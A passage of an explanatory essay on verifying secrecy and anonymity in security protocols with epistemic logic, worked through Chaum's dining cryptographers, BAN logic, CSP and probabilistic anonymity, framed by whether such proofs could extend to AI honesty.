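# Verifying secrecy and anonymity as statements about knowledge, and whether the method extends to AI honesty

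## What it means for an agent not to know something

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Many protocols are meant to stop an eavesdropper from learning a key, or an observer from learning who sent a message. Computer scientists write such requirements in epistemic logic, the logic of statements of the form "agent i knows that φ", where an agent is any participant or observer in the modelled system, including an attacker. Since the early 2000s, programs have been able to check these statements automatically. A successful check proves that the observer does not know the protected fact in any possible run of the modelled protocol.

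Honesty is saying what one believes, whereas truthfulness is saying what is true. A claim that an AI system is honest is therefore partly a claim about what it holds inside it, and researchers have recently begun to write such claims as formulas about knowledge. Whether the proofs used for protocols are a good precedent for proving AI honesty depends partly on whether we can give an exact account of the information each agent has at each moment, as those proofs require. This is easy for a protocol, because somebody designed it, but much harder for a neural network, whose internal state nobody designed. The smallest protocol that shows the whole method is the dining cryptographers protocol with three participants.

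### Chaum's dinner

In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, Chaum (1988) imagined three cryptographers at a restaurant whose waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay their bill anonymously. The payer is either one of the three or the US National Security Agency (NSA). The cryptographers respect each other's right to pay in secret, but they want to know whether the NSA is paying.

The three cryptographers are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each pair tosses a coin behind a menu, so only those two see it. Each cryptographer compares the two coins she can see and announces "same" or "different", giving the true answer if she did not pay and the opposite if she did. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid, and an even number means that the NSA did.

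The arithmetic is short. Write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let c01 be the coin that 0 and 1 share, with c02 and c12 for the other two. Let p0 be 1 if cryptographer 0 paid and 0 if she did not, and let s0 be 1 if she announces "different". The exclusive-or, ⊕, of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The announcements are then

s0 = p0 ⊕ c01 ⊕ c02
s1 = p1 ⊕ c01 ⊕ c12
s2 = p2 ⊕ c02 ⊕ c12

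Combine all three with ⊕ and every coin appears twice, so the coins cancel:

s0 ⊕ s1 ⊕ s2 = p0 ⊕ p1 ⊕ p2

The right-hand side is 1 if one of the three paid, no matter which one, and 0 if none did.

Chaum claimed security only for a protocol "carried out faithfully", under conditions that are easy to overlook. At most one person may pay, because two payers would invert two announcements, the inversions would cancel, and the cryptographers would wrongly conclude that the NSA had paid. Everybody also has to announce correctly, since one false announcement turns an odd result even or an even result odd. The coins have to stay private too. If cryptographer 0 sees c12, she can work out what 1 and 2 should have announced and identify the one who announced the opposite. Two cryptographers who pool their information can always expose the third, and Chaum pointed out that no protocol could prevent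 this, because the third has nobody left to hide among. The coins should also be fair, though fairness serves a different purpose from the other conditions.

### Knowing and considering possible

The total does not depend on who paid, but that alone does not prove anonymity. Cryptographer 0 also hears the three separate announcements and has seen two of the coins, and together these might reveal the payer. To rule this out, we need a definition of what she knows.

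A run is one complete possible execution of a system over time, here one complete way the dinner could go. At each moment of a run, every agent has a local state. In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill take this state to contain all the information the agent has access to. Two moments, in the same run or in different ones, are indistinguishable to an agent if her local state is the same at both. An interpreted system is a set of runs together with a rule that fixes which basic facts hold at each moment.

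Knowledge can then be defined without psychology. Agent i knows φ at a given moment, written K_i φ, if φ is true at every moment that i cannot distinguish from it. Agent i considers φ possible, written P_i φ, if φ is true at one or more of those moments. P_i φ is short for ¬K_i ¬φ.

This kind of knowledge differs from the everyday kind in two ways. Whatever an agent knows is true, because every moment is indistinguishable from itself. The agent also knows everything that follows from her information, including conclusions that would take her a century to draw. This second idealisation is safe for proofs of secrecy, because an observer cannot deduce a fact that does not follow from her information, however clever she is.

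### The 32 runs

Van der Meyden (2017), in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking Using Conditional Independence*, wrote the protocol as a three-step program in which each cryptographer tosses a coin, shows it to a neighbour, and makes an announcement. The program comes with a list of the variables that the cryptographer observes: whether she paid, the two coins she can see, and everyone's announcements. In every starting state, at most one person has paid.

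There are 4 possible payers (0, 1, 2 or the NSA) and 8 ways for the three coins to fall, so there are 32 runs. Suppose that cryptographer 0 did not pay. Before any coin falls, she cannot rule out 24 of the 32 runs. After she sees her two coins, 6 remain, since the payer could be 1, 2 or the NSA and c12 could be heads or tails. After she hears the announcements, either one or two remain.

At the end of the dinner, her local state divides the 32 runs into 24 classes. She paid in 8 of the runs, and she can tell all of these apart, so each is a class of its own. The NSA paid in another 8, and each of these is also a class of its own. In these runs she hears an even result, concludes that no cryptographer inverted anything, and works out c12 from what cryptographer 1 said, so she knows how a coin fell without having seen it. Her local state doesn't record c12, but it fits only one run, and c12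 has a fixed value in that run. An agent's knowledge can therefore go well beyond what her local state records, because it also depends on which runs are possible. This does no harm here, since nobody needs anonymity when the NSA pays.

In the remaining 16 runs, either agent 1 or agent 2 paid, and these runs fall into 8 pairs. Suppose agent 0 sees two heads and announces "same", then agent 1 announces "different" and agent 2 announces "same". If c12 is heads, agent 1 saw two heads and should have said "same", so agent 1 paid. If c12 is tails, agent 2 saw a head and a tail and should have said "different", so agent 2 paid. Agent 0 has the same local state in both runs.

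All 8 pairs have this structure, for a reason that follows from the equations. If we take any run in which 1 paid, make 2 the payer instead, and turn over c12, then s1 keeps its value, because its formula contains both p1 and c12 and the two changes cancel. The same is true of s2, which contains p2 and c12. Cryptographer 0's own coins and announcement don't change either, so the altered run looks identical to her. It also belongs to the system, because 2 could have paid and the coin could have landed the other way. So whenever 1 paid, P_0 p2 is true, meaning that cryptographer 0 considers it possible that 2 paid. The argument also works with 1 and 2 exchanged, and by symmetry with either of the other two diners as the observer.

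The anonymity proof consists entirely of turning over the one coin that 0 cannot see. In these runs, 0 does learn that 1 or 2 paid, so K_0(p1 ∨ p2) is true, while K_0 p1 and K_0 p2 are both false.

An outside observer, who hears the three announcements and sees no coins, is worse off still. There are 24 runs with an odd result and 4 patterns of announcements that produce one, and each pattern leaves her with 6 runs. These are the six for "same, different, same", in the order 0, 1, 2:

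| Payer | c01 | c02 | c12 | Runs that cryptographer 0 cannot tell from this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | tails | tails | none |
| 0 | tails | heads | heads | none |
| 1 | heads | heads | heads | payer 2, with c12 tails |
| 2 | heads | heads | tails | payer 1, with c12 heads |
| 1 | tails | tails | tails | payer 2, with c12 heads |
| 2 | tails | tails | heads | payer 1, with c12 tails |

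Each possible payer appears twice, because turning over all three coins changes no announcement. An even result leaves the observer with 2 runs, and the NSA paid in both.

Chaum proved the same thing for any number of participants. Each participant is a point in a graph, and each shared secret bit (each coin, at the dinner) is a line between two points. After the lines whose bits the observer knows are removed, each group of points that remains connected is an anonymity set, the agents who, as far as the observer knows, could have performed the action. Chaum's theorem is that the observer learns nothing about the members of such a set except whether the number who inverted is odd or even. If the set has m members and n secret bits connect them, every pattern of announcements with the right parity is compatible with exactly 2^(n−m+1) settings of those bits, whoever inverted.

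The dinner is a small case of this. An outside observer erases no lines, so m = 3 and n = 3, and the formula gives the two runs per payer in the table. Cryptographer 0 erases her own two lines, which leaves cryptographers 1 and 2 joined by one coin. Then m = 2 and n = 1, and the formula gives her one run for each suspect.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The K and P argument has not relied on the coins being fair. Van der Meyden's program contains a statement that would ordinarily draw a random bit with even odds, but for K he reads it as a free choice between 0 and 1. Every run in the system counts, however improbable.

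This requirement can hold even when an agent is almost certain of the secret. *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge* (Huang, Luo and van der Meyden, 2011) describes a cryptographer who gives probability 0.999 to one colleague having paid and 0.001 to the other. The requirement holds because she considers both possible, but for practical purposes she knows who paid. This happens, for example, if c12 lands heads 999 times in 1,000 and cryptographers 1 and 2 are equally likely to pay. All 8 pairs of runs remain, and every formula in K and P about the payer has the same truth value as before, but one run in each pair is 999 times as probable as the other.

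Chaum's own argument relied on the coin being fair. He concluded that the two explanations open to a curious diner are equally likely, which is stronger than saying that both are possible. Huang and colleagues checked several probabilistic requirements on the protocol and found that the most demanding one, that no suspect look likelier than any other, was the easiest to violate. Coins with a two-to-one bias were enough to violate it. So "the observer does not know who paid" is a real guarantee, but weaker than it sounds, and anyone who wants the stronger guarantee has to put probabilities into the model.

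### Why no single run can show it

Suppose somebody films the dinner with every coin in view. The film shows that all three coins landed heads, that cryptographer 1 paid, and that the announcements were "same, different, same". Did the protocol keep cryptographer 0 from learning that cryptographer 1 paid?

We cannot tell from the film alone whether 0 knows who paid. In Chaum's system 0 does not know, because 0 cannot distinguish this run from the one in which 2 paid and c12 came up tails. If c12 had heads on both sides, the filmed dinner could still happen exactly as before, but the other run could not. The altered system has only 16 runs, and 0 can tell them all apart, so the payer is no longer anonymous. Whether the same events count as anonymous therefore depends on which other runs the system allows.

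Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden explain in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) that whether an agent knows something generally depends on the set of all possible runs as well as the run that actually occurs, so changing the protocol can change what an agent knows. The definition assumes that the agent knows which runs are possible. A cryptographer who had never heard about the two-headed coin would feel as uncertain as before, but K does not measure an agent's feeling of uncertainty.

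This makes ignorance awkward to test. By contrast, a recording of a single dinner can refute the requirement that an odd number of cryptographers say "different" whenever one of them paid. For anonymity, two recordings can show that cryptographer 0 doesn't know who paid, if 0's local state is the same in both and the payers differ, because 0 then can't tell the two dinners apart. Showing that 0 does know requires establishing that no run in the system matches 0's local state but has a different payer, and no number of recordings can establish that. Someone has to check every run or find an argument that covers them all at once, such as the one that turns over c12.

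### What the agent remembers

For any agent that acts over time, the modeller must decide how much of the past to include in the agent's local state. In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden build several interpreted systems from the same finite model. The systems differ only in how much an agent remembers. On the observational reading, an agent's local state is her present observation. On the clock reading, it is her present observation together with the time. On the perfect-recall reading, it is the full sequence of her observations so far.

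Suppose the outside observer at the dinner hears the three announcements one at a time, and each replaces the one before. Under the observational reading, she has only the third cryptographer's word at the end, so she cannot tell whether the NSA paid or, if it did not, who did. With perfect recall, she has all three words and can take their exclusive-or to find out whether the NSA paid. The observational reading correctly describes what a listener without memory does not know, but a sensible designer would not assume that eavesdroppers forget.

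Gammie and van der Meyden's *MCK*, which introduced a program of that name for checking formulas about knowledge, gives an example where the choice between the observational and perfect-recall definitions changes the verdict. A robot starts at position 0 and moves forward one position per step. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most one. The robot should halt at position 2, 3 or 4, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. The claim to check is that the sensor reads 3 or more exactly when the robot knows it is in the target region. Under the observational definition, the claim is always true. Under perfect recall, the program found it false after two steps, because the robot can work out that it is at position 2 by counting its observations, even if the sensor reads 1. If the robot may stand still on some steps, the count no longer determines its position, and the claim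 is true after two steps but false after three.

Extra memory can split classes of indistinguishable moments but never merges them. So for facts such as who paid, an observer with perfect recall knows everything a forgetful one knows, and possibly more. A proof that she does not know such a fact therefore covers the forgetful observer too, but a proof about the forgetful observer may not hold for her. This is why Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden treat perfect recall as the right reading for security, where the question is how much an agent could possibly learn from what she sees. The choice doesn't matter for a single dinner in van der Meyden's version, because nothing overwrites what agent 0 has observed, so her last observation contains all of it.

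Under perfect recall, the number of possible histories grows as time passes, and Huang and van der Meyden note that no algorithm can decide every formula of their full language of time and knowledge. Programs that support perfect recall therefore accept only restricted kinds of formula, such as claims about what an agent knows after a fixed number of steps. The dinner takes three steps, so it falls within this restriction.

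### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker is a program that checks a formula against every run of a model and usually returns a counterexample when the formula fails. Huang and colleagues place model checking between testing and theorem proving. Testing tries some executions and gives partial assurance. Theorem proving can cover all executions but takes skilled people a lot of work. Model checking covers every run of the model without human help once it has started.

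The input to Gammie and van der Meyden's program has three parts. The first describes the environment, with its possible states, its starting states and the effect of each action. The second gives each agent's protocol and lists what the agent can observe. The third is the formulas to check. For the dinner, the third part might contain the requirement that after three steps, if 1 paid, then 0 considers it possible that 2 paid:

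p1 → P_0 p2

Halpern and O'Neill's full requirement is that if one of the three cryptographers paid, each non-payer must consider it possible that the other non-payer did, and an outside observer must consider it possible that either non-payer did.

With 32 runs, one could do the check by hand by listing the runs, grouping them by cryptographer 0's final local state, and checking whether every group containing a run where cryptographer 1 paid also contains one where cryptographer 2 paid. But a ring of n cryptographers has (n + 1) × 2^n runs, which is 11,264 for ten people and about 22 million for twenty, so the list soon becomes unmanageable. Practical checkers instead compute with compressed representations of whole sets of states.

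If the formula holds, the program reports that it does. If it fails, the program can produce what Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden call an error trace, a partial run that leads to a situation where the formula is false. With the two-headed coin, the filmed dinner would be such a trace. Error traces are less informative about knowledge than about ordinary behaviour. This one shows that 0 knows who paid but not why 0 knows, because the reason is that there is no second run, which no trace can show. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden leave the user to work out the cause from the trace.

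The guarantee covers the whole model, but a person wrote the model and could have written it differently. In *Comparing BDD and SAT based techniques for model checking Chaum's Dining Cryptographers*, Kacprzak, Lomuscio and colleagues (2006) encoded the protocol as a network of communicating automata, which differed from the encoding earlier researchers had used. They report that the key properties about knowledge hold in both encodings, but that some other formulas, especially ones about how the protocol unfolds over time, are true in theirs and not in the earlier one. The agreement about knowledge is reassuring about the protocol's anonymity, but the differences show that a model checker's result applies only to the encoding it is given.

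The part of that text that needs the most care is the list of what each agent observes. If diner 1 blushes whenever he pays and the modeller leaves blushing out, the check will succeed even though diner 0 will know who paid. Chaum's protocol at least specifies which coins each diner sees, which words everyone hears, and what each coin and word stands for, so the modeller can copy the list from it. The designers of a neural network specify the numbers it computes with, but not what those numbers stand for, so anyone who wants to check its honesty this way must first find that out.

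## 1990 to 2005: anonymity and secrecy are defined as ignorance

*A Logic of Authentication* (1990), by Burrows, Abadi and Needham, presents a logic for checking authentication protocols, known as BAN logic after their initials. These protocols are meant to let two parties conclude that they are talking to each other and not to an intruder. Checking a protocol by logic requires writing down what its messages mean, and BAN logic made this an explicit step. According to Wang's *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics* (2010), many people date the formal verification of security protocols from BAN logic.

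Secrecy and anonymity depend on what an attacker does not know, but BAN logic describes only what honest participants come to believe. Between 1996 and 2005, several groups of researchers defined these properties in terms of the attacker's ignorance. Their definitions are more similar than they look, because they use different notations.

### How a BAN proof runs

The logic has a small vocabulary. "P believes X" means that P may act as though X is true. "P sees X" means that P has received a message containing X and can read it. "P said X" means that P once sent a message containing X, and believed X when sending it. "P controls X" means that P is an authority on X, as a key server is on keys. X is fresh if nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol. A key is good for A and B if only A, B and parties they trust will ever know it.

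Most of the work falls to three rules:

- Message meaning: if P believes that P and Q share the key K, and P sees X encrypted under K, then P believes that Q said X.
- Nonce verification: if P believes that X is fresh and that Q said X, then P believes that Q believes X. (A nonce is an expression, such as a random number, that somebody creates in order to be fresh.)
- Jurisdiction: if P believes that Q controls X and that Q believes X, then P believes X.

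Burrows and colleagues applied the rules to Kerberos, a protocol from MIT in which a trusted server S issues a key to A and B. A asks for the key, and S encrypts its reply with a key it already shares with A. The reply contains a timestamp, the new key Kab, and a ticket that only B can read, which contains the same timestamp and key.

In the actual reply, Kab is just a string of bits, and no rule applies to a string of bits. The analyst therefore has to "idealise" the message first, replacing the string with the statement that Kab is a good key for A and B. The derivation for A is then short:

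1. A sees the statement encrypted under the key she shares with S. By message meaning, A believes that S said Kab is good.
2. A believes that the timestamp is fresh. By nonce verification, A believes that S believes Kab is good.
3. A believes that S controls which keys are good. By jurisdiction, A believes that Kab is good.

B reaches the same belief from the ticket. A also sends B a timestamp encrypted under Kab, from which B concludes that A believes in the key too. An optional reply gives A the same assurance about B. Without that reply, A cannot conclude that B exists, because A sees the same messages whether or not B is running.

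The points where a derivation fails are often the most useful. In the Andrew handshake, which gave a client A a new session key from a server B, the last message contains the new key but nothing that A believes to be fresh. The nonce-verification rule therefore doesn't apply, and we can't derive that A believes that B believes in the key. This gap corresponds to a real attack, in which an intruder replays an old final message and makes A accept an old key that the intruder may have obtained in the meantime. Adding A's nonce to the last message fixes both the derivation and the protocol.

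### What a BAN proof leaves out

BAN logic defines "said" so that a participant who sends X believes X at the time. Its guidelines for idealising messages have the same effect, since the analyst may turn a message into a formula only if its sender must believe that formula. The logic therefore assumes honesty, in the sense of saying what one believes. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that, although they allowed for hostile intruders, they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants or to detect the unauthorised release of secrets.

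A and B trust S, so they come to believe that nobody else will ever discover Kab, but no rule covers what an intruder could learn. Idealised protocols also leave out everything that participants send unencrypted. If Kerberos were changed so that A broadcast Kab unencrypted after receiving it, the idealised protocol would stay the same, and A and B could still derive that the key is good.

Burrows and colleagues also analysed a public-key protocol that Needham had designed with Schroeder. They derived that each party comes to believe that the other accepts a certain number as a secret between them. The only weakness they reported was that the parties have to assume the public keys they receive are fresh. As Wang recounts, an attack by a dishonest participant later broke the protocol, a possibility the analysis had excluded from the start.

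The logic also lacked an agreed semantics, an account of when "P believes X" is true that does not depend on the rules. Without one, nobody can show that the rules draw only true conclusions from true premises. Abadi and Tuttle, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (1991), proposed a new semantics because the logic had "created some confusion", although it had also uncovered serious errors in published protocols. Idealisation drew criticism too. Ramanujam and Suresh, in *Challenges for decidable epistemic logics from security protocols*, point to many cases where the logic does not match the protocol's behaviour, and conclude that a simple set of rules cannot capture everything an intruder can do.

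The definition of K from the dinner is an obvious candidate for the missing semantics, but it handles encryption poorly because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of her information. Wang points out that if a message m is in fact m′ encrypted under the key k, and this is true throughout the model, then every agent knows it, whether or not she has k. Overestimating what the observer knows is still safe, but here it would make true claims of secrecy unprovable. A common remedy is to treat ciphertext as a meaningless string for any agent who lacks the key, so that runs with different contents look the same to her. As with blushing at the dinner, whoever builds the model has to decide what goes into the local state.

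### Anonymity as interchangeable events

In *CSP and Anonymity* (1996), Schneider and Sidiropoulos defined anonymity without any operator for knowledge or belief. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a notation for systems whose parts interact by passing messages. Its simplest semantics identifies a system with its traces, the finite sequences of events it can perform.

Let A be the set of events whose authors should stay hidden, such as "donor 0 gives" and "donor 1 gives". Let f_A be the operation that renames every event in A to the same dummy event, and let f_A⁻¹ be the operation that allows any event in A wherever the dummy occurs. A system P is strongly anonymous on A if

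f_A⁻¹(f_A(P)) = P

where equality means having the same traces. So if we take any trace and replace one donor with another, the result must also be something that the system can do.

Suppose one of two donors gives to a charity, which then announces its thanks. Donor 0's gift is always 5, and donor 1's is always 10. Swapping the donors in "donor 0 gives, 5, thanks" produces "donor 1 gives, 5, thanks", which cannot happen. The system is therefore not anonymous, and anyone who sees the sum can tell who gave.

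The observer may not see the sum, so Schneider and Sidiropoulos alter the system to model this before they apply the test. If they hide the payments completely, the observer sees only the thanks, and the donors are anonymous. If the gift arrives in a sealed envelope, the observer sees that something arrived but not how much, and the donors are still anonymous. If donor 1 splits her gift into two payments, hiding them still protects her, but envelopes don't, because the observer can count them. Background noise can also fail to protect the donors. If other people also send gifts of 5 and 10 to the charity, but the thanks can only be for donor 0 or 1, then an observer who has seen a 10 and no 5 before the thanks knows that donor 0 did not give.

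They then encoded Chaum's dinner and checked it with FDR, a model checker for CSP, which confirmed that the payer is anonymous to an eavesdropper at the next table and to each of the other diners. Next they made one of the three coins double-headed, without specifying which one, and anonymity failed in some runs. If cryptographer 0 sees two tails, the coin she cannot see must be the double-headed one, so she knows all three coins and can identify the payer.

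FDR reported this failure with a trace in which cryptographer 1 pays, cryptographer 2 says "same", and cryptographer 0 sees two tails. The altered system cannot perform this trace, because cryptographer 2 would see a head and a tail and, not having paid, would say "different". Cryptographer 2's anonymity when she pays depends on this run being possible. An error trace for a knowledge formula does not show this missing run, so the user has to find it. In this respect, the CSP test gives better feedback.

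With four diners in a ring, two neighbours who pool what they saw still cannot tell which of the other two paid, but two diners who sit opposite each other can. Chaum's graph shows why, since neighbours do not see the coin that the other two share, whereas opposite diners together see all four coins. Each check took about 35 seconds on a workstation of the time, compared with about 5 seconds for three diners.

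Schneider and Sidiropoulos warned that their definition is too strong for some purposes. In an election, two votes have to come from two different voters, but strong anonymity requires that one voter could have cast both.

Syverson and Stubblebine (1999), in *Group Principals and the Formalization of Anonymity*, used the language of knowledge instead. There were already many protocols for anonymous email, browsing and electronic cash, they observed, but little formal analysis of them. One of their definitions, (≥k)-anonymity, requires that whenever a fact φ is true of agent i, the observer o has at least k suspects, counting i:

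φ(i) → P_o φ(i) ∧ P_o φ(i₁) ∧ … ∧ P_o φ(i_{k−1})

They gave many axioms for reasoning about such formulas but no semantics in which all the axioms are sound, as Halpern and O'Neill remark. BAN logic had also lacked such a semantics.

### From minimal to total anonymity

Halpern and O'Neill worked in the other order. They took the runs and local states used above for the dinner as their semantics and asked which formulas an observer j should be unable to know. They write θ(i, a) for "agent i has performed action a, or will perform it". Each of the following formulas must be true at every moment of every run:

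| Action a, performed by i, is … towards j | Formula |
|---|---|
| minimally anonymous | ¬K_j θ(i, a) |
| totally anonymous | θ(i, a) → P_j θ(i′, a), for every agent i′ other than j |
| anonymous up to the set I_A | θ(i, a) → P_j θ(i′, a), for every i′ in I_A |
| k-anonymous | θ(i, a) → there is a set of k agents such that P_j θ(i′, a) for every i′ in the set |

Minimal anonymity is very weak because it holds even if j has narrowed the suspects down to i and one other agent. For total anonymity, which is very strong, j must be unable to exclude anybody but herself.

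Total anonymity nearly always implies minimal anonymity, but the proof needs two conditions. The first is that there are at least three agents. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, a student with only one roommate cannot leave out dirty dishes anonymously. The second is that at most one agent performs the action. Otherwise, j could know that all the others performed it. She would then consider it possible that each of them did, so the formula for total anonymity would be true even though nobody had any privacy.

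Anonymity up to a set is the most useful of these definitions for real systems. Herbivore, a message system of the early 2000s, divided its users into cliques, each of which ran the dining cryptographers protocol. A user could therefore be anonymous up to her own clique, but not beyond it. If every clique has at least k members, the system is k-anonymous, although the k suspects differ from one sender to another. The set in the k-anonymity formula may include i, so the formula has the same force as Syverson and Stubblebine's (≥k)-anonymity. (Halpern and O'Neill match (≥k) with their own (k−1)-anonymity, apparently because they count only suspects other than i.)

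Logicians are still extending k-anonymity. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (2025) concerns agents who want to announce something without revealing who is speaking. If only one agent could know the announced fact, announcing it identifies her. An announcement is safe only if at least three agents know the fact, at least three know that at least three know it, and so on without end.

The CSP definition also fits into the table. Halpern and O'Neill introduce an observer who sees everything except which member of A occurred, and assume that the action happens at most once in a run. They prove that a system is then strongly anonymous on A exactly when the action is anonymous up to the corresponding set of agents with respect to that observer. So a designer can state the requirement as a formula about knowledge and check it with a tool such as FDR.

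Written as a formula, Halpern and O'Neill's requirement for the dinner is, for each payer i,

θ(i, paid) → P_{i+1} θ(i+2, paid) ∧ P_{i+2} θ(i+1, paid) ∧ P_o θ(i+1, paid) ∧ P_o θ(i+2, paid)

where the numbers wrap around, so that 2 + 1 is 0, and o is an outside observer. The formula doesn't need to add that the others consider it possible that i paid, because nobody can exclude the truth. When the NSA paid, the left-hand side is false and the formula requires nothing.

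### "Has done" and "has done or will do"

When Halpern and O'Neill first presented these definitions, they used δ(i, a), "agent i has performed action a", in place of θ(i, a). If θ(i, a) is true at one moment of a run, it is true throughout the run, whereas δ(i, a) becomes true only when i performs a.

Suppose that j receives a signal whenever i is about to perform a, but never finds out when i does it. Then j never knows that i has performed a, so the δ version of minimal anonymity holds. But j still knows who is responsible, so the θ version correctly fails.

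The δ version can also be too strict for total anonymity. Suppose that agent 1 can act only at time 1, agent 2 only at time 2, and so on, and that the observer knows this timetable. If agent 3 acts at time 3, the observer may still think it possible that agent 4 will be the one to act, and so cannot be sure that agent 3 did. Under the δ version, total anonymity still fails, because the observer knows that agent 4 cannot have acted yet.

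If agents have perfect recall, the δ version of total anonymity implies the θ version. Without perfect recall, an observer could know in advance that i will act and nobody else will, then forget this before i acts. The δ version would still hold despite this breach. At the dinner, the choice between the two versions makes no difference, because somebody has paid before the first coin is tossed.

### Total secrecy and the secrecy of keys

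Halpern and O'Neill had already defined secrecy in an earlier paper. Agent i maintains total secrecy towards agent j if

¬K_j φ

is true at every moment, for every fact φ that depends only on i's local state and is not true at all moments anyway. A fact depends only on i's local state if i always knows whether it is true. So j learns nothing whatever about i.

Total secrecy does not guarantee total anonymity. Suppose that Ann and Carol each decide independently whether to give to a charity, and that Dan can see what Carol decides but nothing about Ann. Ann then has total secrecy towards Dan. But if Ann gives and Carol doesn't, Ann's gift is not totally anonymous, because Dan knows that Carol did not give. Total anonymity would require Dan to think that Carol might have given, and Ann's total secrecy does not cover facts about Carol.

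The dinner shows that anonymity doesn't imply secrecy either. The outside observer cannot exclude any of the three as the payer, but she learns something about cryptographer 0's local state when she hears cryptographer 0 say "same". Total secrecy would forbid cryptographer 0 from announcing anything informative, so the protocol could not work.

Minimal anonymity is closer to secrecy. If whether i performs a depends only on i's local state, and is not certain from the start, then total secrecy requires ¬K_j θ(i, a), among many other formulas. This condition fails when i acts only after receiving a message from someone else.

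These definitions concern facts, but what many protocols have to keep secret is a key. Wang separates two meanings of "know" here. To know that B sent a message is to know that something is true, whereas to know a key is to possess a string of bits, which is neither true nor false. Logics for key exchange therefore add a basic statement that an agent has a given string. In Ramanujam and Suresh's version, secrecy of a message m from A to B is

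G(sent(A, B, m) → ¬(I has m))

where I is the intruder and G means "at all future times". They also give a stronger requirement, with K_A ¬(I has m) on the right, so that A knows that the secret is safe and can act on that knowledge. K therefore has a job here too, but it describes what an honest party knows, while the intruder's ignorance is simply a matter of not having the string.

### Function views

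In 2004 Hughes and Shmatikov proposed a definition of anonymity meant to be intermediate between logics of knowledge and notations such as CSP. They treat "who did what" as a function f from actions to agents, and anonymity as a limit on how much of f an observer can see. Halpern and O'Neill explain that an observer's partial view of f has three components: the agents she cannot rule out for each action, some agents she knows did something, and some pairs of actions she knows were performed by the same agent.

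The view is k-value opaque if at least k agents remain possible for every action, and Z-value opaque if no member of the set Z can be excluded for any action. The component for pairs helps when a sender wants to stop an observer from linking two of his messages, which is a different aim from hiding his name. Halpern and O'Neill think formulas about knowledge could express this too, but they did not work out the details.

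They prove that an action is anonymous up to I_A exactly when f is I_A-value opaque at every moment of the runs in which a member of I_A performs it. The restriction to those runs is necessary. When the NSA pays for the dinner, everyone can tell that no cryptographer did, so f is not opaque at all. Without the restriction, Hughes and Shmatikov's condition would fail in this case, even though nobody has lost any anonymity.

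Halpern and O'Neill see no need for an intermediate layer, because runs can describe both systems and knowledge. They accept that function views could be a convenient shorthand, but their more serious objection is that nobody had shown how to add probabilities to a function view.

### Adding probability

To add probability to a set of runs, we give each run a probability. Agent j's probability for a fact, written Pr_j, comes from keeping only the runs that fit her local state and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to 1. An action is then α-anonymous towards j if

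θ(i, a) → Pr_j θ(i, a) < α

With α = 0.5, this is close to what the designers of Crowds, a system for anonymous web browsing, called "probable innocence", meaning that the sender looks no more likely to be the originator than not.

A low α does not guarantee much. Halpern and O'Neill describe 1,002 agents, one of whom, Alice, is trying to work out who performed an action. She gives Bob a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 1,000 agents 0.0009. Bob has 0.11-anonymity, which sounds comfortable, but he is about 111 times as likely as anybody else and is obviously the prime suspect. (Halpern and O'Neill put the gap at more than three orders of magnitude, but their figures give about two.)

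Strong probabilistic anonymity up to I_A excludes this case by requiring that j give every member of the set the same probability:

θ(i, a) → Pr_j θ(i, a) = Pr_j θ(i′, a), for every i′ in I_A

This may be more than any protocol can deliver. If somebody gives Cornell University $5 million, some people were more likely donors than others before the gift arrived, and no method of payment can change that. The donor can reasonably ask only that the payment reveal nothing more. Halpern and O'Neill call this conditional anonymity. Once j knows that somebody other than herself performed a, her probability that i did it must equal the initial probability that i would perform a, given only that somebody other than j performs it.

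Suppose one of the three cryptographers is known to be generous. Given that one of them pays, she pays with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. If she pays, conditional anonymity requires that each of the others end the dinner assigning probability 8/9 to her having paid and 1/9 to the remaining diner having paid. This holds when the coins are fair, and according to Halpern and O'Neill, it is what Chaum's original proof establishes. Oddly, a cryptographer who was certain to pay from the start also has conditional anonymity, even though everyone knows that she paid.

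### A biased coin

Return to the dinner where cryptographer 0 sees two heads and announces "same", cryptographer 1 announces "different", and cryptographer 2 announces "same". If the unseen coin c12 is heads, then 1 paid, and if it is tails, then 2 paid. Now let c12 land heads with probability 0.9, and let 1 and 2 be equally likely payers, each with probability q. Cryptographer 0's probability that 1 paid is

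(q × 0.9) / (q × 0.9 + q × 0.1) = 0.9

If 1 had said "same" and 2 "different", cryptographer 0 would have assigned probability 0.9 to 2 having paid. In every run where 1 or 2 paid, she considers two explanations that differ in c12 and assigns 0.9 to the one that requires heads. If she accuses the person who paid according to that explanation, she is right nine times in ten. But both explanations remain possible, so P_0 θ(1, paid) and P_0 θ(2, paid) are both true, and the dining cryptographers formula holds just as it did with a fair coin.

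Here are the definitions side by side, for cryptographer 0 as the observer in a run where 1 or 2 paid:

| Unseen coin and prior odds | 0's probabilities for the two suspects | Possibility formula | Strong probabilistic anonymity | Conditional anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, equally likely payers | 1/2 and 1/2 | holds | holds | holds |
| Fair coin, one payer eight times as likely | 8/9 and 1/9 | holds | fails | holds |
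| Heads with probability 0.9, equally likely payers | 0.9 and 0.1 | holds | fails | fails |
| Two-headed coin, equally likely payers | 1 and 0 | fails | fails | fails |

Conditional anonymity is the definition that separates the suspicion a protocol creates from the suspicion an observer already had. In the second row, cryptographer 0 was suspicious before the protocol began, and in the third row her suspicion came from the coin. The possibility formula detects a problem only when the coin is completely biased.

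Cryptographer 0 is also the only one who learns anything from a biased c12. Cryptographer 1 sees c12, and the coin hidden from her is fair. The outside observer learns nothing from the bias either if all three cryptographers are equally likely to have paid. As in the earlier table, she considers two runs possible for each payer, one with c12 heads and one with c12 tails. The bias makes one run in each pair more likely and the other less likely by the same amount, so the probability that each cryptographer paid is still 1/3.

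## 2004 to 2017: model checkers verify the dining cryptographers protocol

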